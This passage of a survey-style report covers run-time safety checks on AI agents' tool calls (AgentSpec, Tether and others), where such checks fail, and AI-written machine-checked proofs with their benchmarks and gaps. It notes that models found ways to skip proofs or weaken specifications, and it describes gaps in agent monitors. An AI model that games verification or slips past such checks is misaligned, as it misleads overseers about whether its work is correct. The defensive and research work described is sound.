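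The switch must act while the fallback can still recover. A car doing 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet. But with full braking at 8 m/s² it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry at about 15 metres per second whatever the fallback does. The switch therefore works with the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the fallback, taking over immediately, would keep the system safe from then on. (A barrier certificate for the fallback is one way to describe such a set.) If the switch checks every T seconds, its rule is:

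*The untrusted controller may act for the next T seconds only if, whatever it does, the system stays safe during that time and is in R at the end of it.*

A system that starts in R therefore stays safe, because at each check either the condition holds and the system will still be in R at the next check, or the fallback takes over from a state in R. This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works.

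For the car, the fallback is full braking at a rate a, and R contains the states in which the distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/(2a). The controller in the earlier braking contract could only hold its speed or brake, but an untrusted one might accelerate, at up to some rate A that the engine allows. After T seconds the car's speed is at most v + AT, and it has covered at most vT + AT²/2. The switch can therefore leave the controller in charge only while

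d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2a).

With A = 3 m/s² and a speed of 20 metres per second, this comes to 27.8 metres if the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and 54.6 metres if it checks once per second, so a switch that checks less often has to intervene much earlier. The switch can intervene later if it also reads the controller's proposed action. If the controller proposes to brake gently at 2 m/s² for the next second, 39.3 metres is enough.

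### Shields computed from a model

A shield applies this idea to individual actions. It starts from a model that lists the system's possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. For each state s and action a, a program computes σ(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a risk limit the engineers choose.

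*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the risk over a whole run. If the system starts in a safe state and never reaches one where the shield allows no action, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^m. This guarantee is weak over many steps unless λ is very small. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, and lowering it to 5% over the same 30 steps requires a λ of about 0.17%. The paper also gives an example that reaches the bound exactly, so a tighter bound requires further assumptions about the system.

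The proof assumes that the system's state is known. For a system that estimates its state from camera images, Scarbro and colleagues add conformal prediction, which makes the network return a set of possible states. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set.

The shield was tested on a simulated robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft. The network had to tell apart 15 states, one for each combination of five positions across the taxiway and three headings. Suppose the set of states the robot might be in contains both "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right". Going straight would take the robot off the taxiway in either state, turning left would do so in the first, and turning right would do so in the second. The shield therefore allows none of the three actions, and the robot is stuck.

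A model checker then computed the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps, using the network's error rates on test images. In general, the robot was less likely to leave the taxiway than with an ordinary shield that used only the network's single best estimate. With 95% coverage, it also completed more runs. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Part of the safety gain at those settings comes from runs that ended early.

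The bound for whole runs does not carry over to this shield. Even a single-step guarantee would need calibration images that resemble what the shielded robot sees, but these came from random positions on the taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues leave both guarantees to future work. At 95% coverage, the set could also miss the true state for an average of one or two images in a run of 30.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

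A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file, query a database or send data over a network. A program can intercept each call and check it against a fixed policy before it takes effect. If the call violates the policy, the fallback is to refuse it, which leaves the system unchanged.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such policies. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, it must ask the user first.

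Checks like this matter most when the tool accepts any well-formed request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent whose tools would cancel a booking even if it was non-refundable. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. They added four short checks that read the database before each change. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

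Other policies cover the order of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a 2025 system that can require authentication before any other access. *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if adding it to the calls so far gives the beginning of an allowed sequence. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a company manual, such as one requiring staff to check the distance before booking travel and to take the train for trips under 500 kilometres. It turns the manual into a game between the agent and its environment and marks every call after which the agent could no longer be sure of finishing the task within the rules. Making such a call is the counterpart of leaving the recoverable set. When the shield blocks a call, it also suggests one that would make progress.

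The most thorough of these systems is Tether, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, developed at Google DeepMind for coding agents. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, so Tether runs it first:

1. It executes the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into simple actions such as "copy this file" or "upload this file".
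3. It checks those actions against the policy, and then either makes the changes real or discards them.

Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the server list's label. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

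| Check | Author of the rules | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, code agent | Researchers | 58 of 333 flagged programs | At most 31 of 422 programs |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Researchers | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | None in ten hazard categories |
| AgentSpec, household robot | OpenAI's o1 model | About 4% of blocks | About 29% of hazards |
| Airline database checks | Researchers | 63 of 320 blocks | Not reported |
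| Tether | Researchers | 74 of 1,590 harmless runs | 0 of 344 attacks |

Tether's record covers only runs in which it could trace and interpret every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. It missed none of the 344 attacks in the runs it covered. By the 3/n rule, its miss rate would be below 0.9% if future attacks resembled these, but an attacker would look for gaps. Deliberate attacks on Tether's tracing exposed some gaps, which the researchers then fixed. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

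Some of the 74 Tether blocks counted as wrong were arguably right. In 50 cases the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it contacted a server not mentioned in the task. The other 17 are harder to avoid, because a search through all files also opens the secret ones, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used what was in them.

The rules vary widely in quality even when the same people write them. In an audit of five airline checks, the one for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while the one for baggage was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a fixed rule can be consistent without being correct, and recommends testing policies like any other code, including with scenarios written by other people.

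Models can write rules too, with mixed results. One of o1's rules for the household robot banned pouring, which would stop it watering plants. Some of o1's rules for code recognised only the sensitive files in its examples. Anand and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 translate each manual into logic and compared the result with test cases a second agent had written from the same manual. They caution that agreement between the two does not prove that the translation is right. On one set of office tasks, the share that the open-weight model Gemma 4 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 51% to 72% with the translated rules, compared with 62% under AgentSpec rules.

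Sistla and colleagues also check the policy itself, which is hard to judge by reading because its 24 rules have many exceptions. They used Lean to prove that seven properties hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. One is that secret data never reaches an outside server. These proofs cover only the simplified actions. The team tested the translation from operating-system calls to these actions with randomly generated workflows but did not prove it correct, so it belongs to the trusted base along with the operating system and the network filter.

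### Where run-time checks fail

A run-time check can fail if its information is wrong. If the switch in the car gets its distances from the same camera network as the controller, and the network misses a pedestrian, the switch won't trigger braking. A separate radar helps, provided it doesn't fail in the same conditions. Checks on agents can have the same weakness. Anand and colleagues use a language model to turn task descriptions and tool outputs into facts for the rules, and *ActGov* (2026) uses one to classify where a call's arguments came from. Both then apply fixed rules to the model's output, but misleading text can still make that output wrong. The airline's cancellation check avoids this by reading the booking record. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the check, and in at most one without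 it.

Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft can stop if its shield allows no action while it is taxiing, but not while it is in flight. Refusing a tool call is usually harmless, which is largely why the method suits software agents. But a refusal can do harm halfway through a job, for instance when an agent has debited one account and the check blocks the matching credit. A blocked agent may also fail to find another way to finish its task. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Delay can also do harm. *SOCpilot* (2026) applied approval rules to plans that language models had written for responding to cyberattacks, which removed nearly all policy violations, but an attack may continue while a plan waits for approval.

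A sequence of calls can also cause harm even if each call is acceptable. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a document meant for a partner company, then an internal financial report, and then to email the partner a summary of both. Both reads are allowed, and the partner is a legitimate recipient. To block the email, a check has to record what the agent has read. The check becomes more restrictive over time, because it must treat anything the agent writes after reading a confidential file as possibly confidential. The check also has to cover every route the data could take. Tether cannot follow data through a database, so its only safe policy there is to block the query or ask the user.

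The hardest violations to stop are those that depend on something the check cannot observe. In another of Wu and Gong's cases, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it, with an innocuous name, contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, and nothing in the folder indicates this. Five models, told to work fast and not ask unnecessary questions, broke company policy in 286 of 300 such runs. Adding general rules to their instructions reduced this to 122. A check that could look up every document's and person's permissions in a complete and accurate database, which few companies have, missed 37 of 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 safe runs.

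Other properties are not recorded in any database. *Agentao* (2026) notes that a policy cannot guarantee how an outside service behaves once the agent has permission to call it. The same limit applies to the code that agents write. A coding agent that saves a subtly wrong program to a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks, so someone has to verify the program itself to catch the error. Sistla and colleagues accept that no formal policy can stop attacks that follow every such rule unless it also blocks useful work.

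## How agents produce code with machine-checked proofs

Checks on an agent's tool calls don't catch errors in the code it writes. One way to catch them is to have the agent prove that its program meets a specification, and to accept the program only if a checker accepts the proof. The agent can try many times, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and produces an error message that helps with the next one.

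### The loop on a short function

Take a function that divides a by b using only subtraction, and returns a quotient q and a remainder r. A person writes the specification in Dafny, in the lines that begin with "requires" (the precondition) and "ensures" (the postconditions). The agent writes the body, and its first draft might look like this:

```
method Divide(a: nat, b: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
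  requires b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r
  ensures r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r > b
  {
    q := q + 1;
    r := r - b;
  }
}
```

Dafny can't prove either postcondition. It analyses the loop without running it, so afterwards it can use only the precondition, any loop invariants, and the loop's exit condition, here r ≤ b. This draft has no invariants. The values a = 10, b = 3, q = 0 and r = 0 satisfy the precondition and the exit condition but violate the first postcondition. The program never reaches that state, so this failure comes from a missing invariant rather than a bug, and the agent has to add a = q·b + r.

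With the invariant in place, the first postcondition passes and the second still fails, now for a = 3, b = 3, q = 0 and r = 3. This time the program is wrong. Asked to divide 3 by 3, it stops at once and returns a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 3. The agent changes the loop condition from r > b to r ≥ b, and Dafny can then prove all its obligations:

- At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so the invariant reads a = 0·b + a.
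- If a = q·b + r and r ≥ b, then after one more step a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b), and r − b is not negative.
- If a = q·b + r and r < b, both postconditions hold.
- The loop ends, because r falls by b at every step and can't go below zero. This is where the proof needs b > 0.

Dafny sends each obligation to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. For the second obligation, the constraints are a = q·b + r, r ≥ b, and the negation of the conclusion, a ≠ (q + 1)·b + (r − b). If the solver proves that no values satisfy all three, the obligation holds. Any values it finds are a possible counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, and the product q·b makes this more likely because no algorithm can settle every question about products of unknown whole numbers. If it does, the agent can add a hint, such as the assertion (q +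 1)·b = q·b + b, which the solver proves separately and uses in the larger proof.

Writing such hints used to require a specialist. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists assertions, loop invariants and "decreases" clauses, which show that a loop ends, and notes that most developers have never learned the logic behind them. As a remedy, it proposes a tool in which a language model suggests the hints.

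An agent that is allowed to edit the specification can make the proof trivial, for instance by adding a precondition that no caller could satisfy. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by fixing the specification and letting the model fill only marked gaps in the file. A script searched the new text for ways of skipping a proof, including some that models had come up with during the experiments. The verifier then ran, and any errors went back to the model, which had five attempts on most tasks.

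### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust code) and SPARK (a subset of Ada common in aircraft and rail systems) all rely mainly on automatic solvers, so nobody has to write out a proof that the solver can find. The reason for a failure can be obscure. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes proof obligations on which a solver runs for hours with no sign of whether it will ever finish, and programmers who develop an intuition for what the solver will accept. The solver also remains part of the trusted base.

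In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq, an author builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that reduce a goal to simpler ones. For the second obligation above, one tactic might multiply out (q + 1)·b, and another might cancel the two terms in b. The tactics produce a complete proof object, and a small kernel checks every step. This takes more work than calling a solver, but after each tactic the author can see what remains to be proved, which is more useful to an agent than a solver's timeout.

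The two kinds of tool also lead to different programs. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) implemented a small set data structure in both, storing numbers as bits in 64-bit words. In the Lean version, the maximum number of elements is part of the type, so a programmer cannot construct a set with the wrong number of words. The Verus version is ordinary Rust, with the words and the size in separate fields, and the programmer has to state how they are related. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand and left most of the proofs to AI.

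In August 2026, Lean's developers published two postmortems on flaws in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had therefore been too optimistic, at least about Lean, in thinking it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, even for a language model that makes things up. The developers responded by shipping Lean 4.35.0 with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a development with all of them, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under heavy human supervision and proved that it is consistent, assuming that a standard version of set theory is consistent. Errors in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so there is also a Rust translation, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

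### What the benchmarks supply

Percentages for "verified code" are hard to compare unless one knows how much of the work the benchmark has already done.

| Benchmark | Supplied | Left to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | Formal specification | Program and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean (2025) |
| DafnyBench | Specification and program | Invariants, assertions and other hints | 92.7% (AxDafny, 2026) |
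| CLEVER | Description in English | Formal specification, program and proofs | 1 of 161 problems at first, 59 in 2026 |

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications, and the experiments used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones. The specification defines the number that a list represents and requires the output to represent the sum of the two inputs. The model has to come up with a method, such as adding digit by digit with a carry, and prove that it works. It may choose a method because the proof is easier. In Lean, for example, it could convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add those and convert back, which meets the specification but would make little sense in a library for large numbers.

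Dafny's success rate on this benchmark is about three times Lean's, but the problems differ across the three languages, so the rates don't measure how much easier Dafny is. Nearly two thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus counterpart, and some of those require several functions that must work together. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a plain-language description made no significant difference, and that a few specifications had trivial solutions.

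DafnyBench supplies 782 programs with their specifications, and the model must add only the hints that make the verifier accept them. AxDafny has a language model write these hints and repair them using the verifier's errors. Its success rate of 92.7% is 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result of the same kind. Bursuc and colleagues had already reported 96% for pure verification in Dafny in 2025, up from 68% a year before, so the ranking depends on how one counts, but either figure leaves little room for improvement. AxDafny therefore also introduces 250 competition problems for which the model must write the program as well. It finds that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things. For instance, a proof of correctness doesn't show that a program finishes within a contest's time limit.

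CLEVER starts one step earlier, with 161 short exercises described in English. The model first writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference that a person wrote. It then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed every step for only one exercise. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the benchmark to three coding agents, which completed up to 59 exercises. The strongest agent was Claude Code running Opus 4.6.

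In Claude's first run, its specification was provably equivalent to the reference on 59 of the 161 exercises. In 66 other cases Claude argued that the reference itself was wrong, and in 22 that the English allowed two defensible readings. It found fault with its own specification in nine cases and with both specifications in one, and it ran out of time on four exercises. After further runs and an inspection by hand, Sosso and colleagues listed 80 of the 161 references as arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. On exercises with sound premises, the agents' success rate from start to finish reached 96.2%. This figure is somewhat less reliable than a machine-checked one, because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid readings of the English. Still, by 2026 agents had little difficulty proving that a short function meets its specification.

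### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Libraries in everyday use are far larger than these exercises, and their programmers did not write them with proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that worked on such code in its existing form.

The project took its specifications from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and look for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes any string of bytes to the library and should finish normally. The researchers turned that expectation into a theorem that the compiled program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.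 According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

The theorems are about the machine instructions that a compiler produced for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. A model of the processor defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The proofs still depend on loop invariants, but these now have to describe registers and memory. For the division function, the invariant a = q·b + r would become a statement about the contents of particular registers, and the proof would also have to rule out overflow, because a register holds only 64 bits. If the data were in memory, the invariant would have to specify its location and state that nothing else overwrites it. This approach removes the compiler from the trusted base, and nobody has to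 rewrite the library in another language.

All this makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

Some proof attempts failed because the code was wrong. In this way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For these programs, the theorem applies to the repaired code and not to copies that people already have installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes so that outsiders can recheck them. It is also publishing the specifications of programs that Claude couldn't prove correct.

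Not crashing is a much weaker property than being correct, since a division function that always returned zero would never crash. The project also included two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. A proof can't show that this description matches CPython, so the researchers compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. The interpreters agreed on 99.95% of them, and OpenNET reports that the remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

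The no-crash theorems hold for a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running on modelled versions of RISC-V and Linux. They don't cover errors caused by threads interfering with one another, by loading parts of the program from other files at run time, or by faulty hardware. They also don't cover any part of a library that the fuzz tests don't reach. Anthropic says that most users of these libraries have x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library, glibc, at run time. A proof about the RISC-V version doesn't formally apply to the versions they use, but it is good evidence about them, since most memory errors come from the source code, which is the same for every processor.

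### x86 programs and the Signal protocol

A few days later, the security firm Zellic published a proof for x86, the more common kind of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents it as the first proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc, from when Linux starts the program until it exits.

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, which runs a lot of code before the programmer's own code starts. It executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's project. It also chooses versions of common functions to suit the processor. Its string comparison function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the machine Zellic used, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps for musl's on RISC-V.

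The theorem assumes the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The program has one thread and contains its own copy of glibc, so the theorem doesn't cover dynamic loading either. The program may crash during glibc's start-up, although the theorem limits what it may output before then. If a run gets past start-up, it must end in the specified way. This is a narrow result compared with 239 entry points, but the project had begun only in mid-September, and most of what it built is a general framework that later proofs can reuse.

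In November 2026, Google DeepMind went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved security properties of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked on the compiled ARM version of libsignal, the code that implements Signal's encryption. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million.

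These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. A careful reviewer, reading 400 lines an hour, would need 65 hours to read them. That is a lot for one library but feasible, whereas nobody could read the proofs. The project found no new flaws in the parts it covered. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), it did not cover group chats, the phone apps themselves, key generation, or attacks that exploit side effects such as timing.

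### A round-trip theorem

Libsignal's properties take many pages to state. For compression software, a single line covers the most important requirement, and it also shows how much one line can leave out. Lean-zip is a version of zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, displays its main theorem, which in ordinary notation is:

*For all data smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.*

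So lean-zip will exactly restore any data up to that size that a user compresses with it. This is the most important property for a backup program.

The round-trip theorem doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller than the input, since it also holds if the compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged. It doesn't require the zlib format either, since any private format works if both halves use it. Compatibility with other software has to be shown by tests, which lean-zip passes, or by a theorem about the published standard, like Claude's for the Linux kernel. The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor created. An attacker can send the decompressor any bytes, and the theorem would still be true if some of them crashed it.

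The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to find such weaknesses. Its author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, and told it to attack the library. In one night Claude ran 105,823,818 tests against six parts of the library, such as the code that opens ZIP files. It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no theorem ruled out. The other was a memory error in part of the trusted base, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

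### Proof size, cost and upkeep

The best-known figures for the effort of verifying software by hand come from seL4, an operating-system kernel. Langley recalls that its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Line counts are only a rough guide, though. Dafny's developers say the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times the size of the compiler itself, while the ratio calculated from Brun and colleagues' figures is about two and a half.

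There are fewer direct comparisons of the effort proofs take with and without agents. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the developers of a blockchain report that in July 2025 they spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees. They "would not be surprised" if agents could now do over 95% of that work, but this is an informed guess. The few weeks that Anthropic and Theorem needed for 239 entry points are stronger evidence, since nobody had attempted such proofs for that many libraries by hand.

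A long proof is less of a problem than long code. Langley points out that once a theorem is stated correctly, all that matters about its proof is that one exists, so nobody needs to read it. Longer proofs still take more computing time and memory, and Langley notes that complicated ones can overwhelm a checker. But ordinary proofs are fast to check. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

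Human authors also care about how proofs are structured because code changes. If someone speeds up the division function by subtracting 10·b at a time while r is large enough, the invariant a = q·b + r still holds, and only the obligation for the new step needs a proof. Switching to binary long division would also require new invariants. The specification stays the same in both cases, so if an agent can find the new proof, nobody has to review anything. The seL4 team had to organise its proofs carefully to make such repairs practical, and Langley suggests that cheap automation may make much of that effort unnecessary.

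How much work it takes to maintain a proof depends on what the theorem is about. A proof in Dafny remains valid when the compiler changes, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the compiler. A proof about machine instructions doesn't require that trust, but it applies only to one particular sequence of instructions. If a new compiler version produces different instructions from the same source code, the agents have to adapt hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. For a library that releases updates every week, this could become most of the maintenance work.

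A proof about a separate model of the code can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate functions from CPython's C code into Lean line by line, test each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the translations. The resulting 613,318 lines cover 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern crashes or memory corruption that ordinary Python code can trigger. But only tests connect the translations to the C code, so if a CPython developer edits a function, the proof about the old version will still pass.

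### The case for routine verification

Kleppmann predicts that formal verification will become a normal part of programming because agents make proofs easy to produce, and because they write more code than people can review, so people will need proofs that it is correct. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than read the code himself, and he would prefer the proven code to handwritten code.

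De Moura also says that proofs can speed up development, acting as guardrails that let agents attempt optimisations engineers would normally consider too risky (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). In lean-zip, agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and each change needed a valid proof to be accepted. The library now compresses a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. It uses more memory, and some other libraries are still faster.

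Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, pushed this approach further on a toy problem. FizzBuzz programs count upwards and replace multiples of three and five with words, and programmers have competed for years to write the fastest one. Gopinathan's agents wrote 1,053 lines of x86 assembly, with a single Lean theorem that covers every byte of the output on up to 64 threads. With that theorem to catch mistakes, they kept optimising until even the slowest run produced 334 gigabytes per second, compared with the record of 224 for a human-written program. The result also shows that proofs about multithreaded programs are possible, at least when the specification is as simple as FizzBuzz's.

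Even an unfinished proof can be useful, because writing a formal specification forces its author to decide what should happen in odd cases. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, gave Claude a couple of short prompts to formalise a software kit that the company distributes, and got 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that these bugs were real, but they object to some readers' conclusion that verification is now "a prompt away". When an AI model writes the specification, the formal model of the code and the proof all by itself, the result doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

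Many of the people making the case stand to gain from it. Anthropic and Google sell the models, Zellic sells security reviews, and de Moura created Lean. Anyone can rerun the published proofs, so these interests matter more when judging how typical the examples are. Compression, file formats, encryption and FizzBuzz all have requirements that can be stated precisely, unlike most business software. Lorica advises teams to start with bug-finding and a few important properties. For instance, a team could prove that no transfer in a payment system makes money disappear and that no customer pays twice for the same transaction, but only test the system's screens and reports.

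Tolmach and Klaus conclude that choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the difficult part as proofs become easier to produce. People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications for exercises that a beginner could program, yet half of those specifications were arguably wrong, which supports this conclusion.

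## What a machine-checked proof leaves out

A program with a valid proof can still fail its users. The theorem may require nothing of the program's output, require the wrong thing, or leave out a property that matters. A tool the proof depends on may also be faulty. Researchers documented all four problems in 2026, usually in cases where the proof checker worked correctly.

### Proofs with nothing to prove

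Dafny accepts a method that has no postcondition. It still proves that the method terminates and never reads outside an array, but nothing about the result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in a reproduction of a 2025 pipeline, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the tasks were short exercises, including the 164 in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark.

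| Benchmark | Share of programs Dafny accepted | Share of those with any postcondition | Share of those with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

In the last column, "tied" means that the postcondition mentions at least one predicate or function from a separate specification file. The prompt probably caused the low figures. Its example program has no postcondition and lists expected results in statements that Dafny assumes to be true and the program checks only when it runs. The model copied this pattern. Most of the programs were right anyway, but at least 355 of the 1,625 that Dafny accepted for HumanEval failed a stricter version of the benchmark's tests.

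Vempaty and colleagues stress that a proof can be meaningful even if the program doesn't refer to the specification file. A programmer can write a useful postcondition directly, such as r = 2·x for a function that doubles a number. Their check would reject that program but accept one whose postcondition names a predicate that is always true. The finding that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition is stronger evidence of a problem.

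The paper's example is a method that should return the maximum of a list. In one version, the specification file contains a correct predicate called MaxCorrect, but the method has no postcondition that uses it, so Dafny proves nothing about the result. In another version, MaxCorrect is the method's postcondition, but the predicate only requires the result to be at least zero. The method returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], and Dafny accepts the proof because 0 ≥ 0. A simple search for references to MaxCorrect catches the missing postcondition, but it can't detect that the predicate is too weak.

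Weak predicates were common. A second pipeline, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, rejects any program without such a reference and produces Rust code. Of the 1,080 programs it fully verified on one benchmark, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from errors in the tests. The researchers also tested the specifications of the 1,316 programs that passed on the second benchmark, and only 535 of those specifications (41%) passed. So even when the code was apparently right, the specification usually either could have let wrong code through or covered the wrong inputs.

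### Wrong specifications

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show how easily a specification can go wrong, using the task of finding the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k is absent. They give four faulty attempts:

- The precondition requires every entry to be larger than the one before, which excludes valid lists such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
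- The precondition checks only the list's length, so it admits unsorted lists.
- The postcondition requires a position where k occurs, which rules out the correct answer of −1.
- The postcondition accepts any position where k occurs, so for k = 20 in the list above it accepts position 3, although the leftmost is position 1.

The second and third mistakes make a correct binary search impossible to verify, so somebody is likely to notice them. The first and fourth can let the proof succeed even though the program mishandles repeated entries.

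Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems, while other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

A model may also change the meaning of a statement while formalising it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which a model had to translate the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

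If a model writes the specification after reading the code, it may treat a bug as intended behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests this by giving models faulty programs with their requirements. It calls a specification "misled" if it follows the faulty code, and "weak" if it is too loose to expose the bug. Verification succeeds in both cases. The paper therefore proposes that the model first work out the expected conditions from the requirement alone.

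The formal model of a program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which Claude was asked to model Etcd's implementation of Raft. Etcd is a database that runs on several servers, and Raft is a protocol for keeping such servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

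### Properties outside the specification

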